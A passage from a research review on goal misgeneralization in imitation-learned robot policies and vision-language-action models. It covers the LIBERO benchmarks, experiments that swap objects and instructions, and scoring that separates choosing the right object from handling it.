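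The visible failures here are clear losses of capability. The Walker2d policy kept its right knee extended when it should have bent it, and fell over. Some HalfCheetah policies never started moving. Staying still takes no skill, so the motionless robot shows no retained capability, even if one describes its goal as "stay still".

Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, tested copying more directly in a driving simulator. They took recorded moments when the car was moving and the policy chose to keep driving, and replaced the earlier frames with copies of the current one. This makes the car appear to be standing still without changing the road ahead. The policy switched to stopping in 40.88% of these cases. Stopping is the wrong response to that scene, though some of the switches may be a reaction to an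 unusual input, since a car standing still with a clear road ahead is probably rare in the demonstrations.

To fix this, Chuang and colleagues let the policy use the history only through a module trained to predict the change from one action to the next. This reduced the switches to 16.18% and increased the number of routes the car completed. Wen and colleagues' adversarial method did worse than plain cloning with history in this simulator, which fits their report that it had not yet significantly improved performance on images.

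Two of the driving failures that Chuang and colleagues illustrate may differ in kind. One car stops for a pedestrian and never sets off again, which hardly looks like competent pursuit of any goal. Another drives through an intersection and then fails to stop behind a vehicle. If it was still steering well and following its route, it might have been pursuing a wrong goal, such as "follow the route without stopping". The benchmark counts a route as a success only if the car finishes it in time without a collision. A separate score for following the route, whether or not the car hits anything, would help distinguish a wrong goal from lost capability.

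These experiments don't show whether recent policies with much longer histories still copy their past actions. Chuang and colleagues' remedy reduced the problem but didn't remove it, and in 2025 Banayeeanzade and colleagues left the problem to future research. Some current robot policies avoid its most direct form because they receive no history. For instance, the training objective for π0.5 uses only the current observation and the instruction. For policies that do receive a history, the frozen-frame test would be easy to run, because it needs only recordings and the finished policy.

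### Taking away the spare cubes

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, came closer to measuring skill because they scored each stage of a task. (A different team tested the arm with the bowl and the plate.) In their simulation, one robot arm picks up a red cube and hands it to another arm. During training, six other cubes always lay on the table, with fixed colours and positions. The experimenters removed these six cubes for the test.

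They compared ACT, an imitation method that plans 100 movements at a time, with their own version, Causal-ACT. Causal-ACT applies de Haan and colleagues' search to the 153,600 features that an image network extracts from the camera. The table shows the percentage of runs that reached each stage.

| Policy and test scene | Touched the cube | Lifted it | Handed it over |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT, spare cubes present | 99 | 96 | 89 |
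| ACT, spare cubes removed | 87 | 54 | 23 |
| Causal-ACT, spare cubes removed | 88 | 84 | 82 |
| ACT trained with one to six varied spare cubes, all removed | 100 | 98 | 91 |

Without the spare cubes, ACT still found the red cube in 87% of runs, although the cube's starting position varied within a square 20 centimetres across. It lifted the cube in only 62% of the runs in which it touched it, compared with 97% when the spare cubes were there. Of the lifts, 43% ended in a handover, compared with 93% before. The arm still went for the right object but could no longer handle it reliably. This is a loss of capability, almost the reverse of the coin game, in which the agent kept its skill but pursued the wrong goal.

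It is less clear that causal confusion was responsible. The spare cubes never moved or changed colour in training, so their position and colour couldn't be correlated with the arm's actions. The arm may have used the cubes as landmarks for judging where its gripper was, or the bare table may have been too different from the network's training data. Training with varied spare cubes worked at least as well as Causal-ACT at every stage, and either explanation would predict that it helps.

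Chen and colleagues also ran their network with random features hidden instead of those their search had selected. The network completed the handover in 48% of runs, about twice ACT's rate. Part of Causal-ACT's improvement therefore seems to come from training with features hidden, and the rest from choosing the right ones to hide.

This experiment could not have revealed a wrong goal, because the test scene had only one cube to pick up. To make that possible, every demonstration could start with the red cube on the left of the table and a blue cube on the right. The tester would then swap the cubes and record which one the arm handed over. An arm that smoothly delivered the blue cube would have kept its skill but followed position instead of colour, while an arm that fumbled both cubes would have lost the skill.

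## A study of robot models that replay a familiar task under a new instruction

Chen and colleagues ran a swap much like this one in their September 2026 study, the source of the arm that set a bowl on a cabinet instead of a plate. The study comes close to directly testing whether an imitation-learned policy can keep its skill and apply it to the wrong task. They changed instructions and moved objects in simulation, and recorded both what the arm did and whether it succeeded.

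### LIBERO and LIBERO-PRO

The tasks come from *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 130 simulated tasks. Each task has 50 demonstrations, which people recorded by steering the arm. LIBERO was originally meant for studying how a robot can learn one task after another without forgetting the earlier ones. Developers of VLA models now mostly train on the demonstrations and test on the same tasks.

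Researchers usually test on four suites of ten tasks each. In the Spatial suite, the robot arm always puts a bowl on a plate, and the instruction identifies which of two identical bowls to use by its location. In the Object suite, each task names a different object to pick up. The Goal suite keeps the same objects in the same places and changes only what the arm should do with them. The Long suite has tasks with more steps.

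Many VLA models now succeed in over 90% of these runs, but a score that high doesn't require a trained policy. In *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026) reached 91.7% with a program that stores the demonstrations, finds the recorded moments most similar to the current one, and blends the movements that followed them. They also found that the movements of VLA models in ordinary LIBERO runs stay close to the demonstrated ones. This doesn't prove that the networks work by lookup, since any good imitator should move like the demonstrator in a familiar scene. But a high score isn't evidence against lookup either, because a lookup program can achieve one too.

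LIBERO's test scenes are nearly identical to its training scenes, so Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a stricter version, *LIBERO-PRO*. It changes one thing at a time: the look of the objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. In some informal trials, the instruction was to put the salad dressing in a basket. When alphabet soup replaced the dressing, the arm picked up the soup, and when the spot was empty, the gripper closed on air. When a string of random letters replaced the instruction, the arm still fetched the salad dressing. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the models rely on memorized movements and layouts.

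The benchmark's published scores for changed tasks should be read with care, though, because its code took the instruction from the name of the task file, which still described the old task, while the success check looked for the new one. *Faster and Better?* (2026), an audit of such benchmarks, lists this bug and gives the example of a task where the instruction and the check require opposite states of a stove. The bug is especially misleading for anyone looking for wrong goals, because an arm that correctly follows the instruction it receives appears to be ignoring a new instruction and pursuing the old task. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) cites an independent re-evaluation in which correcting the instruction raised π0.5's success on changed tasks from 4% to 26%.

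Chen and colleagues used the corrected instructions throughout, and their own figures for changed tasks also average about 26%. To check that the new tasks could be done, they wrote a script that reads the instruction and receives the true positions of the objects. It completed 90 of 100 runs on the changed Object tasks, where π0.5 succeeds 11% of the time.

### Changes that call for a different action

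In the study, a nuisance change, such as a paraphrase or a new colour, leaves the required action the same, while a counterfactual change, such as swapping two objects or asking for a different task, requires a different action. The table gives π0.5's success rates in percent, each over 500 runs.

| Suite | Unchanged | Reworded | New appearance | Objects swapped | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
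| Spatial | 98.4 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 46.6 | 53.0 |
| Object | 98.6 | 99.0 | 94.4 | 18.2 | 11.0 |
| Goal | 96.4 | 94.6 | 88.8 | 34.2 | 21.2 |
| Long | 91.8 | 90.8 | 66.8 | 9.4 | 17.0 |

A second VLA model, NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7, shows the same pattern more strongly. After a swap, it succeeds at most 2.2% of the time in any suite. Nuisance changes can also lower success, as they do in the Long suite, but each one lowered it less than either counterfactual change did, in every suite and for both models.

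A policy that repeats what it did in training would pass the first three columns and fail the last two. Averaging all five columns for the Spatial suite gives 79%, which could make the policy seem fairly robust.

### Why narrow demonstrations permit a lookup

Chen and colleagues trace the failures to the demonstrations. Let $T$ be the task, $\ell$ the instruction and $s$ the scene. The conditional entropy $H(T \mid x)$ is the uncertainty that remains about the task once one knows the cue $x$. In most of the LIBERO data,

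$$H(T \mid \ell) \approx 0, \qquad H(T \mid s) \approx 0,$$

so either cue alone identifies the task. The Goal suite is the exception. Its ten tasks share a scene, so the scene leaves $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits of uncertainty and the instruction has to supply them.

Two very different policies can fit such data. A "grounded" policy works out which object the instruction refers to, written $r(\ell)$, finds it in the scene and acts on it. A "lookup" policy finds the demonstrated instruction most similar to the current one and produces the movement that went with it:

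$$\pi_{\rm ground}(a \mid s,\ell) = \pi\big(a \mid g(s, r(\ell))\big), \qquad \pi_{\rm lookup}(a \mid s,\ell) = \pi\big(a \mid k(\ell)\big).$$

Here $a$ is the movement, $g$ locates the object in the scene, and $k(\ell)$ is the closest demonstrated instruction.

The training objective barely distinguishes them. Both models in the study use flow matching, in which training mixes a recorded movement $a$ with random noise $a_0$ to get $a_t = (1-t)a_0 + ta$, and the network learns to predict the direction $a - a_0$ from noise to movement. Under squared error, the best possible prediction is the average of $a - a_0$ given everything the network receives. If the closest demonstrated instruction nearly determines the recorded movement, the scene hardly changes that average:

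$$\mathbb{E}[a - a_0 \mid a_t, t, s, \ell] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}[a - a_0 \mid a_t, t, k(\ell)].$$

A network that computes only the right-hand side therefore has nearly the lowest loss available.

The word "nearly" matters here, as an invented example shows. Suppose a bottle stands 29 cm from the table's edge in half the demonstrations and 31 cm in the rest. The rule "reach for the bottle" has no error. The rule "reach to 30 cm" is always off by 1 cm, so training will push the network away from it. But the rule "reach towards 30 cm and close on whatever stands there" also has no error. If someone puts soup at 30 cm and the bottle at 60 cm, a robot following the first rule still fetches the bottle, while one following the third fetches the soup. Training on these demonstrations can therefore eliminate blind replay without favoring either of the other two rules.

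LIBERO's scenes vary about this little. In 90% of ordinary test scenes, the objects stand on average within 0.3 to 1.7 cm of their places in the most similar demonstration, depending on the suite. Singh and Kanjilal also argue from this data that each task's 50 demonstrations tie an object's identity to its position, because they use almost the same layout. In the original benchmark paper, Liu and colleagues found that meaningful encodings of the task descriptions helped their much smaller networks no more than encodings of task numbers did. That was an early hint of the same problem, since one would expect it if the instruction served mainly as a label.

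The argument shows only that a lookup is possible, and a network may not learn one. But it implies that more demonstrations of the same kind won't help. Chen and colleagues tested this by training on 25%, 50% and 100% of the original data for the same number of steps. Using all the data left success after a swap almost unchanged in three suites and lowered it in the Object suite. Every counterfactual score stayed at least 34 points below the score on unchanged tasks.

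### What the arm did in 381 runs

Low scores don't show what the arm did instead, so Chen and colleagues made their own set of changes. They had an annotator watch 381 runs of π0.5 and compare each run with the original task, the newly required task and the other demonstrated tasks.

| Suite | Runs | Original behaviour | Another demonstrated task | Mixture of tasks | Followed the change | Collapsed |
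|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 120 | 55 | 44 | 0 | 15 | 6 |
| Long | 72 | 56 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Object | 69 | 34 | 6 | 0 | 28 | 1 |
| Spatial | 120 | 55 | 7 | 0 | 51 | 7 |
| All | 381 | 200 | 59 | 5 | 101 | 16 |

The arm followed a familiar behaviour in 69% of runs, followed the changed requirement or nearly did in 27%, and did nothing coherent in 4%. On the same changes, the figures for GR00T-N1.7 were 73%, 14% and 13%.

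These shares depend on which changes the experimenters chose. In 90 of the runs, they had only moved the target by 10 cm or reworded its location, so familiar behaviour could still be right. Of the other 291 runs, 87% show familiar behaviour and only 10% follow the change. Incoherent failure is rare with or without those 90 runs. The figures describe what happens when a change requires new behaviour, not how often a robot in use would do the wrong task.

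The labels are judgements, so a second annotator independently labelled 117 of the runs. The two annotators agreed on the most important distinction, whether the behaviour was familiar, in 91% of these runs (Cohen's κ = 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). With all seven detailed labels, agreement fell to 74% (κ = 0.61), so the finer divisions in the table are less certain. A computer comparison of the robot's paths offers some support for the labels. In 87 of 99 Goal runs that the annotator had matched to a demonstrated task, the most similar recorded path belonged to that same task.

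The Spatial suite has the clearest examples. When the instruction named a new destination for the bowl, the annotator found that the model repeated its original behaviour in all 30 runs, and the simulator's check recorded the original placement as complete in 29. These results easily meet the Amsterdam thesis's definition of goal misgeneralization. The simulator's check also provides the proxy score that most of the planted-cue experiments lacked.

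In the Goal suite, the instruction influenced which task the arm performed, but not in the way its author intended. When Chen and colleagues changed several parts of an instruction at once, the arm switched to another demonstrated task in 21 of 30 runs. A policy that ignored the instruction would have kept doing the original task. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) also observed VLA models defaulting to well-learned tasks under new instructions, and attributed this to reliance on vision.

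This is consistent with the arm fetching salad dressing when given random letters. That task belongs to the Object suite, where the scene is enough to identify the task, so a policy doesn't need the instruction. In the Goal suite, where a policy does need the instruction, the arm switched to another demonstrated task in 44 of 120 runs, compared with 9 of 192 across the Spatial and Long suites, where the scene again identifies the task.

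### Following the wrong object

In the Object suite, Chen and colleagues kept the instruction the same and changed only the scene, which let them separate choosing a target from tracking it. When they moved the named object by 10 cm, the arm followed it in 25 of 30 runs. When they swapped the named object with another, the arm took whatever was now in the usual place in 25 of 30 runs.

The nine trials mentioned earlier combined the two changes, again with a shift of 10 cm, and the arm followed the wrong object every time. Nine trials is a small sample, though, and an arm that did this only 72% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of doing it in all nine.

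The adjustment also has a limited range. Singh and Kanjilal moved the target object by greater distances in the same suite and did 200 runs of π0.5 at each distance and direction.

| Distance moved | Success, first direction | Success, second direction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 cm | 91% | 92% |
| 14 cm | 60% | 61% |
| 21 cm | 40% | 19% |
| 28 cm | 11% | 7% |
| 35 cm | 0% | 0% |

Some scenes at the largest distances were impossible because the object was out of reach or the basket was off the table, but π0.5 also failed in every scene that was possible at 35 cm. The 10 cm shift was therefore well within the range the arm can handle. These results look more like the third rule in the invented example, a familiar reach with a correction at the end, than a search of the table for the named object.

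### Replacing the model's internal state

π0.5 has one part that processes the images and the instruction and another that generates movement. The second part reads a store of numbers, called a key-value cache, that the first part computes. Chen and colleagues examined this cache in 45 Goal runs in which the arm had switched to another demonstrated task. For each run, they compared the cache for the changed instruction with the caches that the ten familiar instructions produce in the same scene. The closest match was the task the arm actually carried out in 34 of 45 cases, where guessing would get four or five. Comparing only the words of the instructions got 22.

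This match could be a by-product of the choice rather than part of what causes the movement, so they also replaced the cache. They ran all 50 pairs of Object tasks in which the second task's object also appeared in the first task's scene, four times each. The arm began the first task as usual, but whenever the movement part read the cache, it got one computed from the second task's opening image and instruction. In 109 of 200 runs, the gripper ended up nearer the second task's object than the first's. This never happened in 200 control runs with the original task's cache.

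The arm did not complete the second task in any of the 200 runs. It also stopped completing the first task, which it had finished in every control run. Replacing the cache changed where the arm went and removed much of its ability to act there, probably because the substituted cache held a frozen picture of another scene instead of the live view the arm needs to guide its grasp.

The effect also varied between pairs. The arm was redirected every time in 25 of the 50 pairs and never in 21. GR00T-N1.7 gave a similar result with a different internal signal. In 121 of 200 runs the arm ended nearer the substituted target, but again no run completed the task. Most of the pairs where redirection failed in GR00T-N1.7 were pairs where it had also failed in π0.5.

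The substituted cache contained both an image and an instruction, so the experiment cannot show which of them redirected the arm. A smaller test on recordings from a real robot suggests that it was mainly the instruction. Swapping only the instruction's part of the cache changed the target of the predicted movement in about three quarters of 48 cases, while swapping only the image's part changed it in about a fifth. The predicted movements in this test were not carried out on an arm.

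### Retraining with the missing cases

If narrow demonstrations permit the lookup, demonstrations in which the same instruction requires different movements should discourage it. Chen and colleagues made such demonstrations by mirroring or shifting LIBERO's scenes and transforming the recorded path to match. They kept a new demonstration only if the arm still completed the task. They then trained on each original demonstration and its transformed counterpart, adding the two imitation errors in a single update. They call the whole method Equivariant Counterfactual Training.

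In an early version, mirroring the Object scenes front to back cut success on the ordinary tasks from 94% to 24%. The mirrored scenes required different movements but looked much like the originals to the camera, so the network had little basis for choosing the right one. Mirroring them left to right, which puts the landmarks in clearly different parts of the image, caused no such drop.

In a controlled comparison, averaged over the four suites and three training runs, the method raised success after a swap from 36% to 59%. Success on new tasks rose less, from 21% to 28%. The retrained π0.5 also behaved differently from the official π0.5. On the 381 test cases, it followed the change in 48% and fell back on a familiar behaviour in 47%. The two models also differ in which parts of the network were trained, so the new data may not explain all of the difference in behaviour.

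The model improved mainly on the parts of the instruction that the new data varied. When the instruction named a new destination in the Spatial suite, completions of the old placement fell from 29 of 30 to 3 of 30. When it named a new object, both versions of the model still picked up the bowl. Every Spatial instruction in both the original and added data names the same black bowl, so the model never had to use the object's name in that suite.

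In the real-arm experiment, a UR5e industrial robot arm had to put one of four objects (two cans, a sweet and a cube) in a box. One model learned from 400 demonstrations in a single layout, and the others from the same number spread over four layouts.

| Test | One layout | Four layouts | Four layouts, trained in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original layout | 40 of 40 | 37 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| Positions absent from training | 3 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
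| The two cans exchanged | 4 of 20 | 12 of 14 | 20 of 20 |

The four-layout models in the last row were replacements trained without the layout that happened to match the exchanged cans. A model trained on a quarter of the single-layout data did about as badly in new positions as the one trained on all of it, so the extra 300 demonstrations barely improved performance there.

This is strong evidence that the data lacked variety. It is weaker evidence about wrong goals, because the real-arm results are only success counts. An arm that can't reach accurately into unfamiliar parts of the table would also fail in new positions, and demonstrations covering more of the table would help with that too.

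Others have widened the data in different ways. *CAST* (2025) keeps the recorded scene and adds new instructions with matching actions. Singh and Kanjilal placed objects at random in over 130,000 simulated demonstrations and also gave their policy an explicit list of object positions. It succeeded in 94% of Object runs after a swap. When they scrambled the list but left the camera images unchanged, its success on the original layouts fell from 97% to 22%, so it was acting on the positions in the list. They changed both the data and the inputs but did not measure how much each contributed.

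Reinforcement learning did not substitute for varied scenes. Chen and colleagues trained the model from the standard demonstrations further with reinforcement learning, rewarding success on the original instructions and scenes. Its scores on swapped objects and new tasks changed by less than four points. In the original scenes, repeating the usual behavior earns the reward just as well as following the instruction.

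### Wrong goal or strong habit

There is a good case for calling these failures goal misgeneralization, because the arm grasps cleanly, adjusts to a displaced object, and finishes a recognisable task that nobody requested. Chen and colleagues call the runs "retrieval-like" rather than describing them as wrong goals, and they stress that the label describes how closely the behaviour matches a demonstration, not the mechanism that produced it.

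Some of the evidence does look more like habit. In the trials by Zhou and colleagues, with the bottle gone, the gripper closed on air, completing a motion that could no longer bring anything to the basket. An arm pursuing the result might do the same if it failed to detect this, but it should then at least search or try again. In one of the five mixed runs in Chen and colleagues' study, the arm was given an instruction with a new combination of two objects. It completed a segment of one demonstrated task and then began a segment of another, which is easier to explain as two habits in a row than as one goal.

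A disturbance during the run would help settle the question. In the tracking experiments, the object had already moved before the arm started, so the policy could succeed by making a familiar reach and correcting it visually, whether or not it would go back for a bowl that someone took out of its gripper.

The arm may also have misinterpreted the request rather than pursued the wrong goal. In most of the Goal runs where the arm switched tasks, the changed instruction had produced an internal state close to that of a familiar one. Someone who mishears "plate" as "bowl" and fetches a bowl is mistaken about what was wanted, but we wouldn't normally say that they want the wrong thing. The behavioural definitions don't make this distinction, since the bowl ends up on the cabinet in both cases. The distinction matters for predicting what the arm will do next, because clearer wording corrects a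 misheard request. Clearer wording wouldn't help in the Object swaps, where the instruction was a familiar one that the arm had followed correctly hundreds of times.

Those swaps also make it hardest to tell a wrong aim from a missing skill. When the salad dressing and the soup are exchanged, the arm's failure can be described equally well as aiming at the usual place instead of the salad dressing or as being unable to find salad dressing anywhere else. Shah and colleagues' definition depends on whether a little tuning would bring out the intended behaviour. The retraining doesn't settle that, because Chen and colleagues trained new models instead of repairing the one that failed. The arm can grasp salad dressing, since it does so in nearly every ordinary run, but it may not be able to pick it out from among other objects, because its demonstrations never required that.

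## Tests that separate choosing the right object from handling it

If a robot arm is supposed to put salad dressing in a basket but delivers the soup that has swapped places with it, a success rate records only that the dressing never reached the basket. Several research groups now score the choice of object separately from the handling of it. Their main results seem to contradict each other. In one study, robot models nearly always move toward the right object but then fumble it, while in others they skilfully handle the wrong one.

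### Different failures behind one success rate

*When Vision Overrides Language* has the most detailed run-by-run record, from a real robot arm running π0.5. In each scene, the experimenters gave 20 demonstrations of one task and one demonstration of each of two others. They then ran every instruction ten times, moving the objects between runs.

In one scene, three identical cups stood at the left, middle and right, and the well-practised task was picking up the middle one. The arm succeeded in 3 of 10 runs when asked for the right-hand cup. In another scene, the well-practised task was picking up some tape that lay near a mustard bottle and a tube of Pringles, and the arm succeeded in 3 of 10 runs when asked for the mustard. In a third, the well-practised task was stacking cups, and the less practised tasks were putting a cup on a plate or in a basket. The arm succeeded in 2 of 10 runs when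 asked to put the cup in the basket. The table sorts these 30 runs by target and handling.

| | Competent handling | Failed handling |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct target** | Right-hand cup 3, mustard 3, basket 2 | Right-hand cup 0, mustard 3, basket 8 |
| **Wrong target** | Right-hand cup 7, mustard 3, basket 0 | Right-hand cup 0, mustard 1, basket 0 |

A success rate counts only the top left cell and merges the other three. It is the product of two rates:

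$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{correct target}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{correct target}).$$

Multiplying the rate of choosing the right target by the rate of success after a correct choice gives 0.3 × 1.0 for the right-hand cup, 0.6 × 0.5 for the mustard, and 1.0 × 0.2 for the basket. The cup and the mustard have the same score, but the cup's failures all came from choosing the wrong target, while the mustard's came from both choice and handling. The basket has the lowest score even though the arm always chose the right target. If the arm always chose correctly and handled objects as well as before, successes would rise from 3 to 10 for the cup and from 3 to 5 for the mustard, and stay at 2 for the basket.

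Goal misgeneralization would appear in the bottom left cell. The cup results are strong evidence of it when the two less practised instructions are combined, although ten runs per instruction is few. When asked for the left or right cup, the arm went for the middle one in 15 of 20 runs and picked it up all 15 times. The top right cell contains limited failures of capability, since an arm that reliably reaches for the right object has kept part of its skill.

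The experimenters also trained policies with two demonstrations of each less practised task instead of one. Success with the basket rose from 2 to 8 out of 10, while success with the right-hand cup went from 3 to 2. The second demonstration apparently improved the placing but not the choice of cup.

*Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) uses a minimal test in which five objects lie on a table, the instruction names one to grasp, and the required motion is the same for all five. A 20% success rate could come from a policy that grasps perfectly but chooses at random, or from one that always chooses correctly but completes only one grasp in five. In *RoboSemanticBench*, Yu (2026) separated these possibilities by controlling for grasp success, and found that many VLA models choose the correct block about as often as chance or less often. When a policy scores below chance, something must be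 drawing it towards the wrong blocks, because a policy with no idea which block to take should do no worse than chance.

### Reaching for the right object and fumbling it

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, built 50 simulated tasks, in most of which the robot has to put one object on another. They varied the objects, the wording and the clutter, and scored each run at three stages. "Intention" is correct if the gripper comes within 5 cm of the right object at any moment. The other two scores are for grasping that object and finishing the task. The table gives the percentages for π0, the predecessor of π0.5, after fine-tuning.

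| Kind of task | Intention | Grasp | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tasks | 99.0 | 77.8 | 47.6 |
| Unfamiliar destination | 100 | 66.1 | 24.4 |
| Unfamiliar object and destination | 84.7 | 56.9 | 21.5 |
| Different verb in the instruction | 88.9 | 63.9 | 38.5 |
| Object described indirectly | 89.5 | 45.4 | 26.4 |
| Object described indirectly, with distracting objects | 38.9 | 17.2 | 10.6 |

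Fang and colleagues call the difference between the first and last columns the intention-action gap, and report correct intention in 80 to 100% of runs for most of the VLA models. One exception besides the last row is SpatialVLA, which came near the right object in only 17.7% of runs when both the object and its destination were unfamiliar.

The 5 cm rule is lenient, but policies can still fail it. Octo Small, a much smaller policy not built on a vision-language model, met it in only 56.6% of runs on the standard tasks.

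The second row is the best evidence of a capability failure with the right aim. The arm approached the correct object every time but finished the task about half as often as in the standard set. However, intention covers only the object to pick up, so an arm that took a carrot to the wrong place would still get full credit for it. Some of the failures counted as poor execution could therefore be wrong choices of destination. π0 also failed more than half of the standard tasks, so the gap between approaching the right object and finishing the task is partly due to poor handling that was already present before the tasks were changed.

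Choice and handling were also not fully independent. When only the destination changed, the rate of grasping the same object varied by up to 40 percentage points, although the grasp should have been identical. The two factors in the formula are therefore a way to sort results and need not correspond to separate parts of the policy.

### Handling the wrong object well

*When Vision Overrides Language* keeps LIBERO's familiar simulated scenes but changes the instruction to a different task that is possible in the same scene. It scores both the requested task and the familiar one, which the demonstrations paired with that scene. On average over four sets of tasks, π0.5 touched the requested object in 30.8% of runs and completed the requested task in 13.2%. It touched the familiar object in 65.6% and completed the familiar task in 60.9%.

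Choosing the wrong object explains most of this, but not all of it. π0.5 completed the familiar task about 93% as often as it touched the familiar object, but completed the requested task only about 43% as often as it touched the requested object. Even when it reached for the requested object, it was worse at the requested task, which it had practised less.

To find out how much skill the wrong choices were hiding, the experimenters removed the familiar object from one set of scenes and left the instructions unchanged. π0.5's success on the requested tasks rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. This comes close to meeting Shah and colleagues' capability condition without any tuning, since the same network did the task once its usual target was gone. By Everitt and colleagues' ratio, the policy used roughly 45% of its capability when the familiar object was present, assuming that 54.4% is what it can do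 and that random movement achieves nothing.

The experimenters then tried to strengthen the instruction's influence. At each step, their method computes one movement with the instruction, $a_{\rm instr}$, and one without it, $a_{\rm none}$, and exaggerates the difference:

$$a = a_{\rm none} + \omega\,(a_{\rm instr} - a_{\rm none}).$$

With $\omega = 1.5$ for π0.5, if the instruction would shift the gripper 2 cm towards the mustard, the robot shifts it 3 cm. In the version that worked best, a separate model trained without instructions supplies $a_{\rm none}$. This version reduced π0.5's completion of the familiar task from 60.9% of runs to 36.2%, but raised its completion of the requested task only from 13.2% to 21.7%. If no run completed both, the share that completed neither rose from about 26% to 42%, so turning the arm away from the wrong task often left it completing no task. The robot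 may have lacked the skill for the requested task, or the exaggeration may have spoiled its movements, since too much guidance made handling less accurate in the experiments.

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found an even stronger preference for the familiar object. They changed the instruction to name another object that was visible and within reach, and counted committed approaches separately from completed tasks. In LIBERO's Object suite, π0.5 approached the original object in 86.5% of runs and the requested one in 13.0%. On a real arm, the figures were 80.8% and 10.8%. Two models that also learn to predict video approached the original object in more than 96% of simulated runs.

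### Why the results seem to clash

In many of Fang and colleagues' scenes, the only objects are the one to move and its destination. An arm that reaches for the carrot when there is nothing else to pick up can find a carrot, but it may not have used the word "carrot" to choose it. These scenes mainly vary the shape and appearance of the objects, which makes handling harder. The other two studies make choosing harder by using familiar objects and giving instructions that conflict with the usual task.

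Fang and colleagues' own results support this explanation, because the models they tested also choose badly when the instruction mentions another object in the scene. When told to put a carton of orange juice on a plate, π0 approached the carton in 87.5% of runs. With an orange nearby, it approached the carton in 1.4% of runs and moved some other object in 77.8%. SpatialVLA's rate of approaching the carton fell from 100% to 0%. Extra objects alone need not cause this, since π0 still approached a carrot in every run when the objects around it were unrelated. But when the instruction called the carrot a rabbit's favourite vegetable and the scene included a toy rabbit, π0 approached the carrot in only 33.3% of runs.

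The orange-juice test doesn't measure how skilfully the robot handled the wrong object. It counts a "wrong object attempt" whenever the robot moved something other than the carton, so an arm that set the orange neatly on the plate would score the same as one that knocked it across the table. These runs belong in the bottom row of the two-by-two table, but we can't tell which column.

The scoring rules differ too. Coming within 5 cm of an object is easier than touching it, and a gripper may do either on its way to something else. In one set of tasks in *When Vision Overrides Language*, π0 touched the requested object in 70.9% of runs and the familiar one in 37.1%. These add up to 108%, so it touched both in at least 8% of runs. The table below compares five results, each scored by its own rule.

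| Test | What counts as a correct choice | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| π0, unfamiliar destination | Gripper comes within 5 cm | 100% |
| π0, orange near the juice carton | Gripper comes within 5 cm | 1.4% |
| π0.5, less practised task in a familiar scene | Gripper touches the object | 30.8% |
| GR00T-N1.7, another object in the Object suite | Committed approach | 1.3% |
| GR00T-N1.7, another task in the Goal suite | Requested task completed | 96.0% |

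The last two rows are the most striking because they concern versions of the same model, and the strictest rule goes with one of the highest scores. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) report the 96.0% in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*. When they gave the policy the instruction for another of the Goal suite's ten tasks, it did that task. In the Object suite, where the scene alone identifies the task, it kept doing the usual one. GR00T-N1.7 can therefore follow instructions very well or hardly at all, depending on whether its demonstrations required it to.

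When the scene implies the task, a policy can also succeed without using the instruction, so a successful run doesn't show that it can choose the right object when told to. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA model without instructions and tested it on 24 simulated household tasks. It succeeded in 44.6% of runs, compared with 47.8% for the model trained with instructions. In three of the LIBERO suites, it succeeded in 86% or more. In the Goal suite, it succeeded in only 9.8%, about what choosing randomly among ten tasks would give, while the model trained with instructions reached 97.4%.

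Lian and colleagues explain this much as Chen and colleagues do, by how little doubt the scene leaves about the task, and they add a bound. With $v$ for the camera images, $\ell$ for the instruction and $a$ for the action,

$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v).$$

The left side measures how much information the instruction and the action share once the scene is known. If the scene nearly determines the instruction, that amount must be close to zero.

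The 3-point difference shows that this benchmark would barely reveal a policy that ignored its instructions. It doesn't show that the model trained with instructions ignores them, because the two networks were trained separately, one of them without instructions. Removing the instruction from a trained policy is a more direct test, and the effect varies widely between models. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, average success over the four LIBERO suites fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5, and from 94.2% to 18.5% for π0.

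Another of Lian and colleagues' results is harder to classify. They trained a model on recordings of real robots, without instructions, and tested it in SimplerEnv, the simulator that Fang and colleagues had extended. It failed in almost every run, which Lian and colleagues regard as their key evidence that such a policy relies on a visual shortcut. But the standard SimplerEnv scenes contain little besides the object to move and its destination, so even without an instruction, a policy has few wrong objects to choose. The policy may instead have been unable to control the arm because the simulated images looked different from its training data. The success rate alone can't distinguish this from choosing the wrong object.

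*Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* reports both weaknesses in the same high-scoring models. Their behaviour stays the same when the meaning of the task changes, but breaks down under trivial changes to the surroundings. One would expect this of a policy that has tied a practised movement closely to a familiar scene.

### When the right action is to stay still

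These tests all give the robot a task, but Jang and colleagues tested what six trained models do when the correct response is to hold still. They ran each model with an empty instruction from 200 starting positions in the Goal suite's kitchen, and checked after every step whether the robot had completed any of the ten tasks. They counted a robot as not starting only if it touched nothing, completed nothing and kept its arm within 5 cm of where it began.

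With an empty instruction, every model moved in every run. Five of them completed a task that nobody had requested in 30.5% to 94.0% of runs, and π0.5 did so most often. "Do something" and "xxx" had much the same effect as an empty instruction. The usual success rate misses this behaviour because LIBERO assigns one task to each starting position and checks only that one. A version of GR00T-N1.7 that Jang and colleagues fine-tuned themselves had a success rate of 6.5% with an empty instruction, but it completed one of the ten tasks in 63.0% of the same 200 runs.

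The sixth model, SmolVLA, completed a task in 2.5% of runs, although its gripper went to the stove first in 198 of 200. Since it was the weakest of the six with ordinary instructions, it may have been attempting a task and failing.

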